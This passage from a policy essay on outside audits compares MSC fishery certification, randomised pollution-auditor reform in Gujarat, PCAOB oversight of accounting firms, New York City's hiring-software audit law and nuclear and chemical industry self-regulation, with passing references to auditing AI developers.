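North Sea saithe, a relative of cod, shows how much certification depends on the limit that fishery managers set. Gutiérrez and colleagues put the certified stock at 37% of *B*<sub>MSY</sub>, with fishing 27% above the sustainable rate. The stock would have failed a limit of half of *B*<sub>MSY</sub>. But in *Is a stock overfished if it is depleted by overfishing?*, Froese and Proelss put the managers' limit at only about 20% of *B*<sub>MSY</sub>, so the stock counted as being above it. Weak public management can therefore weaken the label, even when a private auditor follows the standard faithfully.

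### Objecting to a certificate

Conservation groups and others who took part in an assessment can object to the result within 15 working days of the certifier's final draft report. Until 2025, an independent adjudicator, normally a lawyer, decided whether each objection had a reasonable chance of success, encouraged the parties to settle and held a hearing if they couldn't.

Objections were hard to win. Under the rules that Christian and colleagues describe, an objector had to show a serious procedural irregularity and a score so unreasonable that "no reasonable certification body could have reached such a decision". The adjudicator therefore reviewed the certifier's conduct rather than deciding afresh whether the fishery was sustainable. Even after a successful objection, the certifier made the final recommendation. Objectors also had to pay a fee, which Jacquet and colleagues put at up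 to £15,000 until August 2010, when the MSC cut the maximum to £5,000. A Danish nature group gave up its objection to a mussel fishery because of the cost.

In the Pacific hake fishery, off the United States and Canada, managers set the highest catch limits ever in 2008, although the stock had fallen far from its peak in the 1980s. Canadian scientists took the unusual step of writing a minority report against the quota. A new assessment in 2009 supported their view, but the certifier didn't consider it, even though it appeared while the certifier was still at work. The conservation group Oceana and the Monterey Bay Aquarium objected. The adjudicator ruled that MSC procedures allowed the certifier to leave out the new assessment, and added that the assessment predicted a decline only to the lower limit, so the fishery could have passed anyway.

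Christian and colleagues counted 19 objections up to 2012, only one of which stopped a certification. They conclude that the principles are too lenient and leave certifiers too much discretion. Fisheries certified despite an objection made up 12% of certified fisheries with available data but 35% of the certified catch, so some of the largest fisheries had drawn objections.

The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) instead measures success by how often objections change an assessment. The council's *The MSC objections procedure* gives a later count, which covers 46 completed assessments with objections since 2001. Only two fisheries failed to get a certificate, but four objections in five led to some change in the assessment. After environmental groups objected to the North Sea brown shrimp fishery, for example, it agreed to do more to protect habitats and to collect better data on the other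 species it catches.

Both counts can be right, because an objection can change an assessment without stopping the certificate. The MSC's figure doesn't distinguish a binding new condition from a minor correction, and it comes from the organisation under criticism. The critics weren't neutral either, since Christian works for the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition, which lodged two of the 19 objections, and other contributors came from Greenpeace and Oceana, which also lodged some. A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many objections deserved to succeed.

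Since February 2025, the accreditor, ASI, has had a larger role in objections under a pilot described in the Marine Stewardship Council's *The MSC objections process*. ASI first investigates whether the certifier followed the assessment process and publishes its findings. The certifier must respond and make any necessary corrections before deciding on the certificate. ASI can still refer a case to the adjudicator. The pilot brings in fisheries expertise at the start and should make objections less of a contest between lawyers, but objectors still have to challenge how the certifier worked.

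### The dispute over stock health

In 2012, two research groups compared certified stocks with the international benchmarks and reached seemingly incompatible conclusions. Gutiérrez and colleagues compared 45 certified stocks with 179 uncertified ones, including 25 whose fisheries had been advised at pre-assessment not to continue with certification.

| Share of stocks | Certified (45) | All uncertified (179) | Advised not to continue (25) |
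|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than *B*<sub>MSY</sub> | 74% | 44% | 16% |
| Fished below the maximum sustainable rate | 82% | 65% | 52% |
| Smaller than *B*<sub>MSY</sub> and fished too hard to recover | 9% | 28% | 44% |

The last row is the basis for the claim that certified seafood is three to five times less likely to come from harmful fishing. The sample covered 85% of certified landings, but left out salmon, shellfish and small fisheries without suitable data. Six of the paper's contributors, including Gutiérrez, worked for the MSC, according to a correction to the paper's statement of interests (Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2019).

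Froese and Proelss found that 31% of MSC-certified stocks with usable data were both too small and still subject to overfishing. They lacked suitable information for 11% of certified stocks. Much of the argument that followed was about the word "overfished". Froese and Proelss apply it to any stock that fishing has reduced below *B*<sub>MSY</sub>, because international treaties oblige states to keep or rebuild stocks to that level. The MSC applies it only to stocks below the lower limit and calls stocks between that limit and *B*<sub>MSY</sub> "depleted".

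*Rebuttal to Froese and Proelss ''Evaluation and legal assessment of certified seafood''* (Agnew, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2012) analysed 45 certified stocks and found that none was overfished by the MSC's definition. It also objected to Froese and Proelss's estimates of *B*<sub>MSY</sub>. Froese and Proelss answered that they had used the official estimates wherever these existed. They added that the MSC's own analysis basically confirmed their criticism, because it showed 12 of the 45 stocks below *B*<sub>MSY</sub> and seven subject to overfishing.

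It confirms only part of the original result. If seven stocks were subject to overfishing, then at most seven of 45, or 16%, could have been both too small and being overfished at the time, about half the original 31%. The corresponding figure from Gutiérrez and colleagues is 9%. Different samples and different estimates of *B*<sub>MSY</sub> probably explain much of the gap. But even the lower figures mean that a shopper could buy certified fish from a shrinking stock, and the label would not distinguish it from fish caught in a healthy one.

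Both sides agree that certified fish is more likely to come from a stock in good condition than fish in general. Froese and Proelss still recommend buying it, because they found 47–69% of stocks certified by the MSC and a rival label to be in good condition, compared with about 15% of stocks worldwide.

Some of the remaining uncertainty comes from the public assessments. Gutiérrez and colleagues list Pacific hake at 75% above *B*<sub>MSY</sub> in 2010. Christian and colleagues, citing a 2012 assessment, say the same stock was still below its target of 40% of the unfished level. The two papers used different assessments and different targets. A certifier would also have had to choose between such numbers.

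### Whether certification improved the stocks

A reliable label may simply identify fisheries that were already well run. Gutiérrez and colleagues tested this by tracing stocks back to 1970. Stocks that were later certified began to diverge from the others in the 1980s, more than a decade before the MSC issued its first certificate, and have on average been above *B*<sub>MSY</sub> since 1980. Certified stocks grew by about 45% over the last ten years of the data, compared with 9% for the others, but much of this growth came before certification, because 40% of the certified stocks had gained their certificates only in the previous two years.

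How stocks fared after certification is less clear. Gutiérrez and colleagues had more than five years of post-certification data for only ten stocks. Seven grew, and three shrank slightly but stayed above *B*<sub>MSY</sub>. Of the 20 stocks that Froese and Proelss followed, 12 were below *B*<sub>MSY</sub> when certified and should have been recovering. Six of these grew, two stayed about the same and four shrank. Of the eight that started at or above *B*<sub>MSY</sub>, four shrank, though only one fell below it.

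Neither result measures the effect of certification, because neither comes from a comparison with similar uncertified stocks over the same years. Gutiérrez and colleagues acknowledge that establishing cause would require such a comparison and longer records. The fisheries data do show strong self-selection, as among Mexico's certified forests.

Public management is the more likely source of the long-run difference. Gutiérrez and colleagues note that most certified fisheries are in developed countries with strong governments and good data, and think public agencies were already managing these stocks well. They attribute the recoveries among their ten stocks partly to catch quotas, closed areas and minimum landing sizes. In the Eastern Baltic, a strict rebuilding plan for cod cut the rate of fishing by 80% in five years, while the amount of spawning fish tripled. In New Zealand, the hoki stocks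 were below *B*<sub>MSY</sub> when they entered the scheme under a rebuilding plan, and later grew by 300%.

These cases also lack a comparison group, and fish stocks can change in similar ways from natural causes. The pollock stock in the eastern Bering Sea surged after a climate shift in the 1970s, then fell by 64% between 2004 and 2009. Still, a quota or closed area directly reduces the number of fish boats can catch, while certification can only encourage someone to adopt such measures.

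Where the state already manages its fisheries well, certification can add outside scrutiny and a reason to fix particular faults. An annual audit of the Iberian sardine fishery found the stock below its limit, and the fishery lost its certificate in January 2012. In Chile, objectors to the certification of the austral hake fishery worried that its gear could trap albatrosses. The MSC says the fishery was certified in 2019, after a new national law on fishing gear passed and the fishery committed to improvements. Certification may also benefit fishermen financially. Christian and colleagues report that the price paid to fishermen in an American albacore tuna fishery rose by 32% after certification, though they don't say how much it would have risen otherwise.

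A fishery in a poorly governed country has less to show an auditor. Of the 447 fisheries that applied for pre-assessment, 35% were advised not to proceed because of major weaknesses in management. A fishing company can improve its nets and its records, but it can't easily create a fisheries agency where none exists. The MSC has adapted its assessment method to give fisheries with little data a chance of certification, but this risks certifying a stock that nobody understands well. In 2011 WWF, which had helped to found the MSC, objected that there was too little data to support the management of Suriname's shrimp fishery, but the fishery still got its certificate.

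### North-east Atlantic mackerel

Mackerel in the north-east Atlantic swim through the waters of several rich countries with capable fisheries agencies. ICES advises on the total catch, but the governments have repeatedly failed to divide it among themselves.

National quotas can add up to more than the total catch scientists advise. Suppose scientists advise 100,000 tonnes, and five countries each believe they are entitled to 30,000. If each country sets its quota at that level and enforces it strictly, their boats can legally take 150,000 tonnes.

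Christian and colleagues found only one successful objection. Marine Scotland, part of the government of a rival fishing nation, brought it against a Faroese mackerel fishery in 2010, after the Faroe Islands had left the international talks and set their own catch limit. The same year, certifiers warned already certified fisheries to bring the total catch, including that of countries outside the certified fleets, back under an international agreement. The deadline passed at the end of 2011, and the certifiers suspended the certificates (Marine Stewardship Council, *Mackerel certificates suspended by certifiers*).

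The fisheries later regained their certificates, but the dispute continued. In September 2018, ICES warned that the stock had fallen below a sustainable level. Catches exceeded the scientific advice, and governments had not agreed on a recovery plan or on rules for reducing the catch as the stock declined. Certifiers therefore suspended the certificates again on 2 March 2019. Bloomberg's *Holy Mackerel* reported that the suspension affected fisheries in eight countries and barred those fisheries from selling newly caught mackerel under the blue label.

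ICES then revised its model, and the new estimate put the stock back above the sustainable level, but the auditors kept the suspension in place. According to the Marine Stewardship Council's *MSC mackerel certificates will not be reinstated despite healthy stock*, they did so because of the continuing dispute over quotas and the lack of a long-term strategy. Their decision is evidence against the view that certifiers always favour their clients, since the new estimate would have helped justify reinstatement.

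The suspension penalised fleets for something their governments had failed to do. Certifiers also suspended the certificates for two other stocks in the region, Atlanto-Scandian herring and blue whiting, after governments missed a 2020 deadline to agree on how to share them. The Marine Stewardship Council reported that assessors had set that deadline in 2015. No fleet had exceeded its own quota, according to a commentary that Saving Seafood republished. Fleets can stay within their quotas and still overfish a stock, as the five-country example shows.

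Seven years after the mackerel suspension, governments still have no comprehensive agreement. For 2025 they agreed on a total catch of 576,958 tonnes, in line with ICES advice, but not on how to divide it. Baird Maritime's *North-East Atlantic coastal states reach agreement on mackerel, blue whiting and herring* reports the EU's statement that combined national quotas had exceeded the advice every year since 2010 and that the stock was declining significantly. In December 2025, the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands made an arrangement without the EU. Wider talks in March 2026 ended without progress, according to The Brussels Times article *North Atlantic mackerel talks stall as overfishing fears clash with diplomacy*.

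The total catch limit has dropped from about 740,000 tonnes in 2024 to about 300,000 in 2026. In a June 2026 statement, which Perishable News republished as *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026), the Commission called the stock's condition critical and singled out Russia, which had set itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes. The Commission is a party to the dispute, and Russia was not solely responsible for the overshoot since 2010.

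Governments have penalties that certifiers lack. In June 2026, the other members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), the treaty body for the region's international waters, limited Russia to 1,495 tonnes of mackerel in those waters. They also barred their own vessels from refuelling Russian boats that exceed the limit or transferring fish to or from them. The EU began applying the measures in July and has refused port entry to vessels carrying mackerel caught above the limit, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown*. It is too early to know whether the measures have reduced the catch.

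In the autumn, ICES raised its advice for 2027, though the stock was still a concern. A majority in NEAFC adopted the advised total of 352,938 tonnes over Russia's opposition, the Russian trade outlet Fishnews reported in *НЕАФК дала рекомендации по промыслу на 2027 год*. An industry group representing 58 companies is still calling for a full sharing agreement. The MSC estimates that boats caught about 7.5 million tonnes more mackerel, herring and blue whiting over the past decade than scientists advised, according to Fishnews in *ИКЕС повысил рекомендации по скумбрии, путассу и сельди*. None of the region's fisheries for these three species now has an MSC certificate. The certifiers correctly identified the missing agreement and withdrew the label, but the fleets that lost it could not make their governments agree.

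## Audits required by law: factories, company accounts and hiring software

Critics of the Marine Stewardship Council suspected that certifiers are lenient with the fisheries that pay them. Economists tested the same suspicion about pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat by changing who chose and paid them. The economists picked factories for the new arrangement by lottery, so self-selection can't explain the results.

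### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court, which thought inspections were failing, required a yearly outside audit of the plants most likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollutants, and sent a report to the plant and the board.

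Regulators, auditors and plants all considered the scheme's audit reports unreliable, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The scheme had safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. But the board gave the reports only a cursory review, and manufacturers went to court to have the scheme scrapped because the board did nothing with them. In 2010 the High Court ruled against the manufacturers and told the board not to let the data "collect dust in the archives", according to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016).

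Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and some auditors would sell a report for as little as 10,000. Visiting a typical textile plant three times and having the samples analysed cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For the audit years 2009 and 2010, 233 of them came under a reformed system and 240 stayed under the old one.

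The reform had four parts. The researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, which the plant had to accept. They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the work and left a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers linked each auditor's pay to accuracy, measured against the re-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

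Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning their auditors. The auditors had reported airborne particles within the legal limit at 93% of these plants, and between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of them. The re-checks found 59% of the plants over the limit and only 19% in that range. A reading just under the limit was convenient to invent because it showed compliance without looking suspiciously good.

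Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings. The reform cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors at reformed plants still placed 39% of particle readings in the narrow band, compared with 14% in the re-checks. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants it audited under the reform. The improvement therefore didn't come from better auditors joining the reform.

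The plants also polluted less under the reform. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions directly, leaving out plants in a parallel experiment on inspections. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower under the reform, with a standard error of 0.10. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine because the plants had long records of violations.

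The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants did most of the cleaning up and many of them were still over the limit afterwards. These plants probably responded most to accurate audits because they expected the board to act on the results. The board threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where they found less than 1.5 times the limit.

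Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Accuracy pay started a year later than the rest, which provides some evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at reformed plants had been falling during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. This suggests that accuracy pay mattered, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, and something else could have changed that year. There is also tentative evidence that re-checks worked by themselves, since auditors under the old system reported more accurately after a surprise re-check at one of their plants. The data don't isolate the effects of random assignment or central payment.

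### When honesty pays

A simple inequality helps explain why the parts might need one another. Let *p* be the chance of a re-check, *L* the auditor's loss from being caught, and *V* the value of keeping the client. An auditor who cares only about money will report honestly if

*p* × *L* > *V*

Under the Gujarat rules, an audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, which would earn it 360,000 rupees at the old average fee. Suppose an honest report would cost the team one client, worth 24,000 rupees, and being caught lying would cost it a full year's income. The team would then make more money by lying if the chance of a re-check were below one in fifteen. At a 1% chance, the expected loss from lying is 3,600 rupees, but the experiment's 20% chance raises it to 72,000 rupees, which makes honesty more profitable.

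This assumes that the regulator punishes every auditor it catches. If it withdraws certification in only one in ten of those cases, the expected loss at a 20% re-check rate drops to 7,200 rupees, and lying becomes profitable again. Gujarat's severe penalties did little because hardly anyone expected the board to use them.

Re-checks can also fail if a reputation for leniency attracts enough business. If that reputation brings in four plants instead of one, *V* rises to 96,000 rupees and exceeds the expected loss of 72,000. Random assignment removes this reward because plants can no longer pick a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one. A plant could still offer a bribe, but the bribe would have to cover the auditor's expected loss. Higher fees increase that loss. If every audit paid 45,000 rupees, a year's income would be 675,000 and the expected loss from lying would be 135,000.

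The inequality leaves out the money an auditor saves by skipping the measurements. Duflo and colleagues put the cost of doing the work properly at about 26,000 rupees per plant, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates of accuracy pay was only 17,500 rupees. On these figures, accuracy pay alone would not have made honest work profitable, so the auditors who did it were probably also worried about losing future assignments.

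According to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations and supported this one, the board's leadership approved three of the four parts in 2012: random assignment, a fixed fee and re-checks by academic auditors. The changes took effect in January 2015. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but they warn that these numbers rest on strong assumptions. They also followed the plants for only two years, and over a longer period the re-checkers might start colluding with the auditors.

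India's national Environment Audit Rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025) now also require random assignment of registered auditors to projects. They allow the government to debar auditors who falsify data, and they leave audit fees to later guidelines. But they list audits assigned by the company responsible for the project among an auditor's tasks. If that lets companies choose their auditor, the old conflict of interest could return.

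### Company accounts after Enron

In Gujarat, a second engineer could take the same reading from the same pipe. Re-checking company accounts takes more judgement, and so would re-checking a frontier AI developer. An accountant has to decide whether an estimate is reasonable and how much evidence is enough. American law had long required listed companies to have their accounts audited, but that did not prevent the energy company Enron, which had hidden large debts, from collapsing in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also sold it consulting services.

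Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit corporation that works under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock markets. The board registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects firms and disciplines them (SEC, 2026). The board is an accreditor with legal powers, since a firm must register with it to audit a listed company. Most of its money comes from a compulsory levy on listed companies and brokers, so its inspectors don't depend on the goodwill of the firms they inspect.

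The company still chooses and pays its auditor, but the Act gave that choice to a committee of independent directors instead of the managers, and restricted the other services an auditor can sell to a client. Three former SEC chairmen also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. The Act therefore concentrated on the left side of the inequality, making auditors more likely to be caught and giving them more to lose, while an audit firm still has a strong reason to keep a large client happy.

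The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least once every three years. Its inspectors select some of a firm's audits and look for serious deficiencies, where the firm signed off on a company's accounts without enough evidence to support its opinion, even if the accounts may be correct. The law requires a public report on every inspection, although some criticisms of a firm's internal quality control stay confidential.

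The four largest audit firms, Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers, audit companies that make up about 80% of the American stock market by value. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) reports that PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the firms' audits they examined in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young, the rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years.

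A falling rate could mean that the audits improved, that the inspectors became more lenient or that they chose easier cases. The blog's writer doubts that better auditing explains all of the latest drop. If the recent trend had continued, the rate for 2025 would have been between 14% and 17%. The writer suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings after firms objected, partly because the reports for all four firms carried the same date in 2025 but were spread over nine weeks in 2026. The writer admits that this evidence is circumstantial, and the law keeps any objections confidential.

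Even the earlier improvement doesn't show that inspection made audits better, because the board inspected all four firms throughout, leaving no comparison group. A better test would also need a measure that doesn't depend on the inspectors, such as how often companies later had to correct their accounts.

The PCAOB has survived an attempt to abolish it, but it has lost some of its funding and most of its board. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have closed the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced four of the five board members (Parker Poe, *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*, 2026). The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent forty years at Ernst & Young. The SEC (2026) also cut the board's budget for the year by 9.4%, to $362.1 million.

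One argument for cutting the budget was that audits had improved. The PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget* raises the question of whether falling deficiency rates should justify fewer staff, given that rising rates had justified more. Cutting staff would make sense if audits would stay good without inspection. But if auditors took more care because they expected inspectors, cutting inspection would remove the reason for the improvement.

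The board has also proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (Cohn, 2026) reported in June that Logothetis wanted to revamp the inspection programme. By August the board was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

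The SEC has set up its own group to investigate misconduct by auditors. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) takes this as a sign that the SEC may become the main enforcer. That would not necessarily weaken enforcement, because the SEC, unlike the PCAOB, does not have to keep its cases secret until they are settled or decided. The SEC's chief accountant says audit firms drag out PCAOB cases because of that secrecy.

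### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144, which New York City enacted in 2021 and put into effect in 2023, was one of the first laws anywhere to require an independent audit of software for bias. It covers "automated employment decision tools", such as programs that score or rank job applicants. An employer that uses one must have had it audited within the past year and must publish a summary of the results. According to Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, employers must also notify applicants and let them request an alternative.

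The auditor mainly calculates an impact ratio. If a tool selects 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.8 (40% divided by 50%). American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

Missing data can also make a tool look fairer than it is. Suppose another 25 Black applicants did not state their race, and the tool selected five of them. Its real selection rate for Black applicants would be 45 out of 125, or 36%, and the ratio would be 0.72. An auditor who counts only applicants with a recorded race would still report 0.8.

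The city's rules specify what the auditor must report but leave much of the method open. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they don't settle how the auditor gets access to the software, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An employer may leave some historical data out of the audit if it discloses the choice. The city doesn't inspect auditors the way the PCAOB does. It also doesn't register them, though some newer state schemes for AI auditors would.

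But the larger weakness is that employers decide whether they need an audit. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. For example, a recruiter might look at a software score, a CV and interview notes. If the employer decides that the score counts no more than the interview, the law doesn't cover the tool. The employer doesn't have to report or explain this judgement to anyone.

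Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *Null Compliance*, a study of how many employers were following the law. Student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. These low numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because an employer without a report might use no such software, might have decided that its software was outside the definition, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider cannot tell which explanation applies.

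Because employers decide for themselves whether Local Law 144 applies to them, the published audits are also hard to interpret. Nearly all the audits the study found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer that expects a bad result has a good reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it. The law therefore has the same self-selection problem as a voluntary scheme, even though it is formally compulsory.

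Gujarat's audit law applied to plants based on what they produced, where their waste water went and how much there was. About 30% of the plants in the experiment still submitted no report in a given year, and some disputed that they had to, but the board could check all three criteria to find out whether a plant had to submit an audit. To find out whether an employer needed an audit, New York's enforcement agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, would need to know how much weight a recruiter gave to a score.

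In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the agency's enforcement of the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the agency's handling of complaints. The agency had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Not all of these may be violations, and the Comptroller's staff, like any outsider, had difficulty knowing which tools the law covered.

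The review also found that the agency did little to look for violations on its own initiative (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). Relying on complaints works poorly because applicants may not know that software scored them, particularly if the employer has decided it doesn't need to tell them. The agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Better enforcement should catch more employers who ignore the law, but an employer could still lawfully avoid an audit by giving the software's score no more weight than an interview.

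## Industry bodies and delegated checks: nuclear power, chemicals and aircraft

New York's enforcement agency couldn't easily find out how employers used a piece of software. Regulators of nuclear power, chemicals and aircraft have a harder problem, because the companies employ most of the people who understand the technology well enough to check it. All three industries therefore do part of the checking themselves. American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants through an industry body. Chemical companies follow a code run by their trade association. Aircraft manufacturers employ engineers who approve parts of new designs on the government's behalf.

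### Nuclear operators inspect one another

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there worked out what was wrong in time, but nobody passed a clear warning to the crew in Pennsylvania.

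Within weeks of the Three Mile Island accident, utility executives were planning an organization through which they could help one another with safety. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) opened before the end of 1979, and every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States joined. INPO's directors later told the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), that the industry had "equated safety with compliance with regulation". According to *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, INPO had no legal authority over the utilities, and the industry did not intend it to replace the NRC.

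INPO sets standards for running a plant well that go beyond what the law requires. Companies help to develop the standards, but INPO has the final say, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington research institute. Its inspection teams combine INPO staff with experienced people on loan from other plants. Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reports that the teams visited 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months. Borrowed inspectors know where a plant's staff might cut corners, and they bring good ideas back to their own plants. They also have a reason to be lenient, since the people they inspect may later inspect them.

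INPO grades each plant from 1 (the best) to 5 and reports the grade to the company's chief executive. It doesn't publish the grades, but the other chief executives see a ranking of the best and worst performers at a closed session of INPO's annual conference, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*.

The other chief executives care because an accident at a rival's plant would cost them money. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damage exceeds the plant's own insurance, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute. They could also expect expensive new rules and public pressure to close their plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees called the companies "hostages of each other" in his 1994 book of that name, and considered their self-regulation a surprising success.

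Insurers add to the pressure. The mutual insurer that covers the plants' property considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Devanney, a blogger who thinks much more highly of INPO than of the NRC, says it would be nearly impossible to insure a plant outside INPO.

If a company still refuses to improve, INPO can turn to the regulator. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that INPO had twice shown its assessment of a plant to the NRC. The NRC then inspected the plant itself, and in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees described the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO's steps resemble the lower levels of an enforcement pyramid, with the state's power to close a plant at the top.

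Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, shows how the NRC and INPO can reinforce each other. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little success. In March 1987 the NRC closed it after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then told the owner's board that top management was at fault, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the plant was closed and losing money.

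### How much of the safety record is due to INPO?

American reactors have become much more reliable. According to the US Energy Information Administration, they produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and around 90% in most years since the early 2000s. Output is partly a measure of commercial success, but it also reflects how well companies run their plants, because faults and forced shutdowns reduce it. No American commercial reactor has had another meltdown. For 2025, the NRC placed 90 of 95 reactors in its highest performance category, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

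The industry also had near misses. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressurised water. Both the NRC and INPO had inspected the plant while the damage was growing. Severe accidents are so rare that a good safety record does not rule out a dangerous fault.

INPO's contribution is hard to isolate because every company joined and other things changed too. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, point out that in concentrated industries almost all firms tend to join a self-regulatory scheme together, which leaves no comparison group. After Three Mile Island, the NRC also imposed many new requirements and stationed more inspectors at the plants. From the 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, which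 gave owners a stronger financial reason to avoid shutdowns, and some larger companies bought plants from weaker operators. INPO's inspection reports might help separate these causes, but they are confidential.

The case for INPO therefore depends mainly on the mechanism and on examples such as Peach Bottom. These make it plausible that INPO contributed, but don't show how much.

INPO's reputation has led people to propose similar bodies for other industries, including, more recently, AI. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered one for offshore drilling. William Reilly, its co-chairman, said that any such body would supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010). The commission thought that the oil industry's reputation, and perhaps its viability, depended on its "lowest-performing members", as in the nuclear industry (World Nuclear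 News, *Nuclear power a leader in safety*). But oil companies compete for drilling sites and technology, whereas most American utilities in 1979 had a regional monopoly and lost little by sharing what they knew. The oil industry did set up a safety centre in 2011, but placed it inside the American Petroleum Institute, its main lobbying organisation.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry also organised itself after a disaster. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public blamed the whole industry, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt.

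Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes covered subjects such as pollution, process safety and emergency planning, but set no limits on releases. The pollution code, for example, required an "ongoing reduction of wastes" but set no minimum amount. King and Lenox note that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel persistent offenders but never did, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law was part of the reason, since it often restricts the penalties companies can impose on one another.

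King and Lenox compared members with non-members between 1987 and 1996, using the reports on toxic releases that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's releases with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

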